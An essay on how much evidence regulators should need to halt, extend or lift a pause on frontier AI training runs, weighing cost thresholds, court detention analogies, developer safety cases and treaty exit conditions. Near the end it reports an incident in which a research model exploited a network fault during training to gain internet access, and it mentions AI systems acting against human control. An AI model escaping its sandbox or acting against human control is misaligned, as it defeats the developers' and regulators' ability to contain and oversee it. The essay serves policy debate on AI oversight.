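*F* is 12 in both columns. *M* is the expected damage minus the 12 that a halt would lose, which comes to 3 for the sceptic and 1,188 for the worrier. If the evidence puts the chance that the run is dangerous at 30 per cent, the sceptic should let it continue and the worrier should stop it.

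They agree about how much harm the halt and the catastrophe would each do. They disagree only about how often a dangerous run would end in catastrophe, which nobody can measure because none ever has. Surveys don't settle it either. Respondents from leading AI conferences were divided in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, with 38 per cent seeing at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

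Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help, because the threshold would drop to zero and any rumour would justify a halt. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI might rule forever, which would also be an infinite loss. With infinite losses on both sides, the formula yields no threshold.

The 10 per cent figure also refers to the risk from AI development as a whole. Stopping one run removes only part of that risk, because others continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The 10 per cent figure is therefore a much better argument for an agreement that covers everyone than for halting one developer on weak evidence.

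A government can also be cautious in choosing what has to be proved. If it fears dangers it cannot yet identify, it can set a low compute limit and still require strong proof that a run exceeded the limit, which the chips' logs can usually provide. This would give both camps much of what they want, but only where the violation is easy to prove. For a hidden data centre or an ambiguous capability test, the government still has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting.

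### A short halt that lapses

The Court can detain a suspect on reasonable grounds if arrest appears necessary, for example to stop a continuing crime. Its decision on guilt may come years later. A short halt to AI training could serve a similar purpose by keeping things from getting worse while testers find out more.

A very short halt needs hardly any proof. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically when nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The alert may be false, but the pause does little harm if someone checks the alert within the hour.

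The same reasoning applies to halts of days or weeks. Suppose the regulator stops the run for testing, and the tests reliably show whether the run is dangerous. If it is, the halt continues for the full three months. If it isn't, training resumes and the developer has lost only the time the tests took. *F* is then the cost of that time, and *M* is unchanged.

| Time needed for testing | Cost if the run is safe | Sceptic's threshold | Worrier's threshold |
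|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0.4 billion | 12% | 0.03% |
| 30 days | $4 billion | 57% | 0.3% |
| 60 days | $8 billion | 73% | 0.7% |
| The full 90 days | $12 billion | 80% | 1% |

If the evidence makes danger 30 per cent likely, even the sceptic should now accept a three-day halt. That agreement would end if testing took a month, and real tests are slower and less reliable than the ones assumed here. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

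The table also shows why renewing a halt should require more proof. A 30-day halt that a regulator renews twice is as burdensome as a 90-day halt, so it should need as much proof. If each renewal requires only the evidence that justified the original order, the regulator could stop a run indefinitely on provisional evidence. It could also restart the count with a new allegation each time, so any limit should apply to the total number of days that a run has been stopped.

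Regular review is not enough to prevent this. The Court's rules require judges to reconsider a suspect's detention before trial at least every 120 days. Laurent Gbagbo still spent more than seven years in custody, because the Prosecutor had no fixed deadline for meeting a higher standard of proof.

Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes his comparison with a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The wait would apply to every such model, so the regulator would not need evidence of danger. That seems reasonable for a limited delay that leaves other uses of the model alone. But according to Mynavi News, the responsible agency could extend the wait, and its summary mentions neither a maximum nor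 a standard of proof for extensions. To extend the wait beyond 90 days, the agency should have to present specific evidence about the model, because otherwise a short delay could become a ban that no one had to justify.

A firm deadline also has a drawback, because the run resumes even if the tests are still inconclusive and nobody knows whether it is safe. Scher and colleagues would be unlikely to accept that. One compromise is to replace the halt with a milder restriction. When OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after a pause of its own, it barred them from the internet (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*). A regulator could impose the same condition for a further fixed period while the tests continue, and the developer would lose much less than under another month's halt.

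### Making the developer prove safety

So far the regulator has had to prove that a run is dangerous. A law could instead require the developer to prove that it is safe, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. The main argument for this is that the developer already holds most of the evidence.

OpenAI endorsed a version of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), writing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI added that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. By November, the company had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to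 outside customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

Shifting the burden to the developer does not settle how much proof is needed. If a developer must show that its run is 99 per cent likely to be safe, the run stops whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent, which is the worrier's threshold. If the developer only has to show that the run is more likely safe than not, it may continue with a 49 per cent chance of danger. People who disagree about how bad a halt would be will therefore also disagree about how strong a safety case must be.

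OpenAI has not said how good that is. In another September post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company hoped that international standards would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Two months later its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

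Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where their record is mixed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

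Training makes it harder to build a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it similarly. An engineer can describe the route an aircraft will fly and the loads on its wings, but a developer that wants to continue a training run has to argue about a model that does not exist yet and may gain abilities nobody predicted. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

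OpenAI's guidelines include a sensible safeguard against wishful thinking inside the company. Several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. But they all work for OpenAI, and a veto could delay a product their colleagues are counting on. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

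An outside panel would be a better judge, especially if it also heard from experts assigned to challenge the developer's argument and evidence, much as defence lawyers challenge the Prosecutor's at the Court.

Even with a good panel, developers should not have to prove that every run is safe. No test can show that a model has no hidden abilities, so a very high standard would amount to a ban, and large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than smaller ones. It makes more sense to require a safety case only for the largest runs or, as in the illustrative scheme, once the regulator has justified a lasting halt.

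### What should it take to lift a halt?

Developers have so far decided for themselves when to resume after a halt. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended but did not say how much.

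On 20 September a research model exploited a network fault during training and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). NDTV reports that it resumed with tighter security, and that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Without a standard set in advance, outsiders could not tell whether those vulnerabilities should have kept the halt in place. Their discovery does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since it had begun searching for such weaknesses and every complex network has some.

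Anthropic's current delay is just as open-ended. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

The cost rule suggests that the threshold for lifting a halt should be the same as the threshold for imposing it, as long as the costs have not changed. The Court does this for detention before trial, where judges must release a suspect once the conditions for the warrant no longer hold. Under the illustrative scheme, however, the regulator must show that danger is about 75 per cent likely to justify a halt, and the developer must then show safety to have it lifted. If the safety case had to show that safety was 90 per cent likely, a run with a 50 per cent chance of danger could continue if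 it had never been halted, but a halted run with the same chance of danger could not resume.

That difference is hard to justify by cost alone. It does give the developer a strong reason to produce evidence that no one else can, and it keeps a run from stopping and starting whenever a test result changes. Those reasons justify a gap between the two thresholds, but probably not one this wide.

An international halt is harder to end, because governments have to agree on what would make AI development safe. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early. He then graded several possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by how accurately they track the risk and how easily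 governments could verify them.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers can spend the time preparing for a sprint |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limit could cause an incident |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | A state that has to take part could block it |
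| Enough progress on safety and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |

The condition that is most informative about the danger is also the hardest to verify. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but after the system opened to the public, several people did within five days. A panel that had lifted a halt after the first result would soon have been proved wrong, so a test of this kind should include a public trial before anyone relies on it.

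Finke also considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the agreement. He writes that the agreement would end if it substantially lowered the risk, which must be a slip, since that would be a reason to keep it. The idea is reasonable, but governments may weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the council and refuse to be bound by its estimate.

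He recommends setting a five-year limit now and having a new organisation propose conditions for relaxing it during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI systems acting against human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

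Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until development is safe, so a deadlock would prolong it. Under Finke's plan, a deadlock favours the states that want to resume, because the limit expires after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. Governments may not sign without that expiry, but training could then resume without anyone having shown that it is safe.
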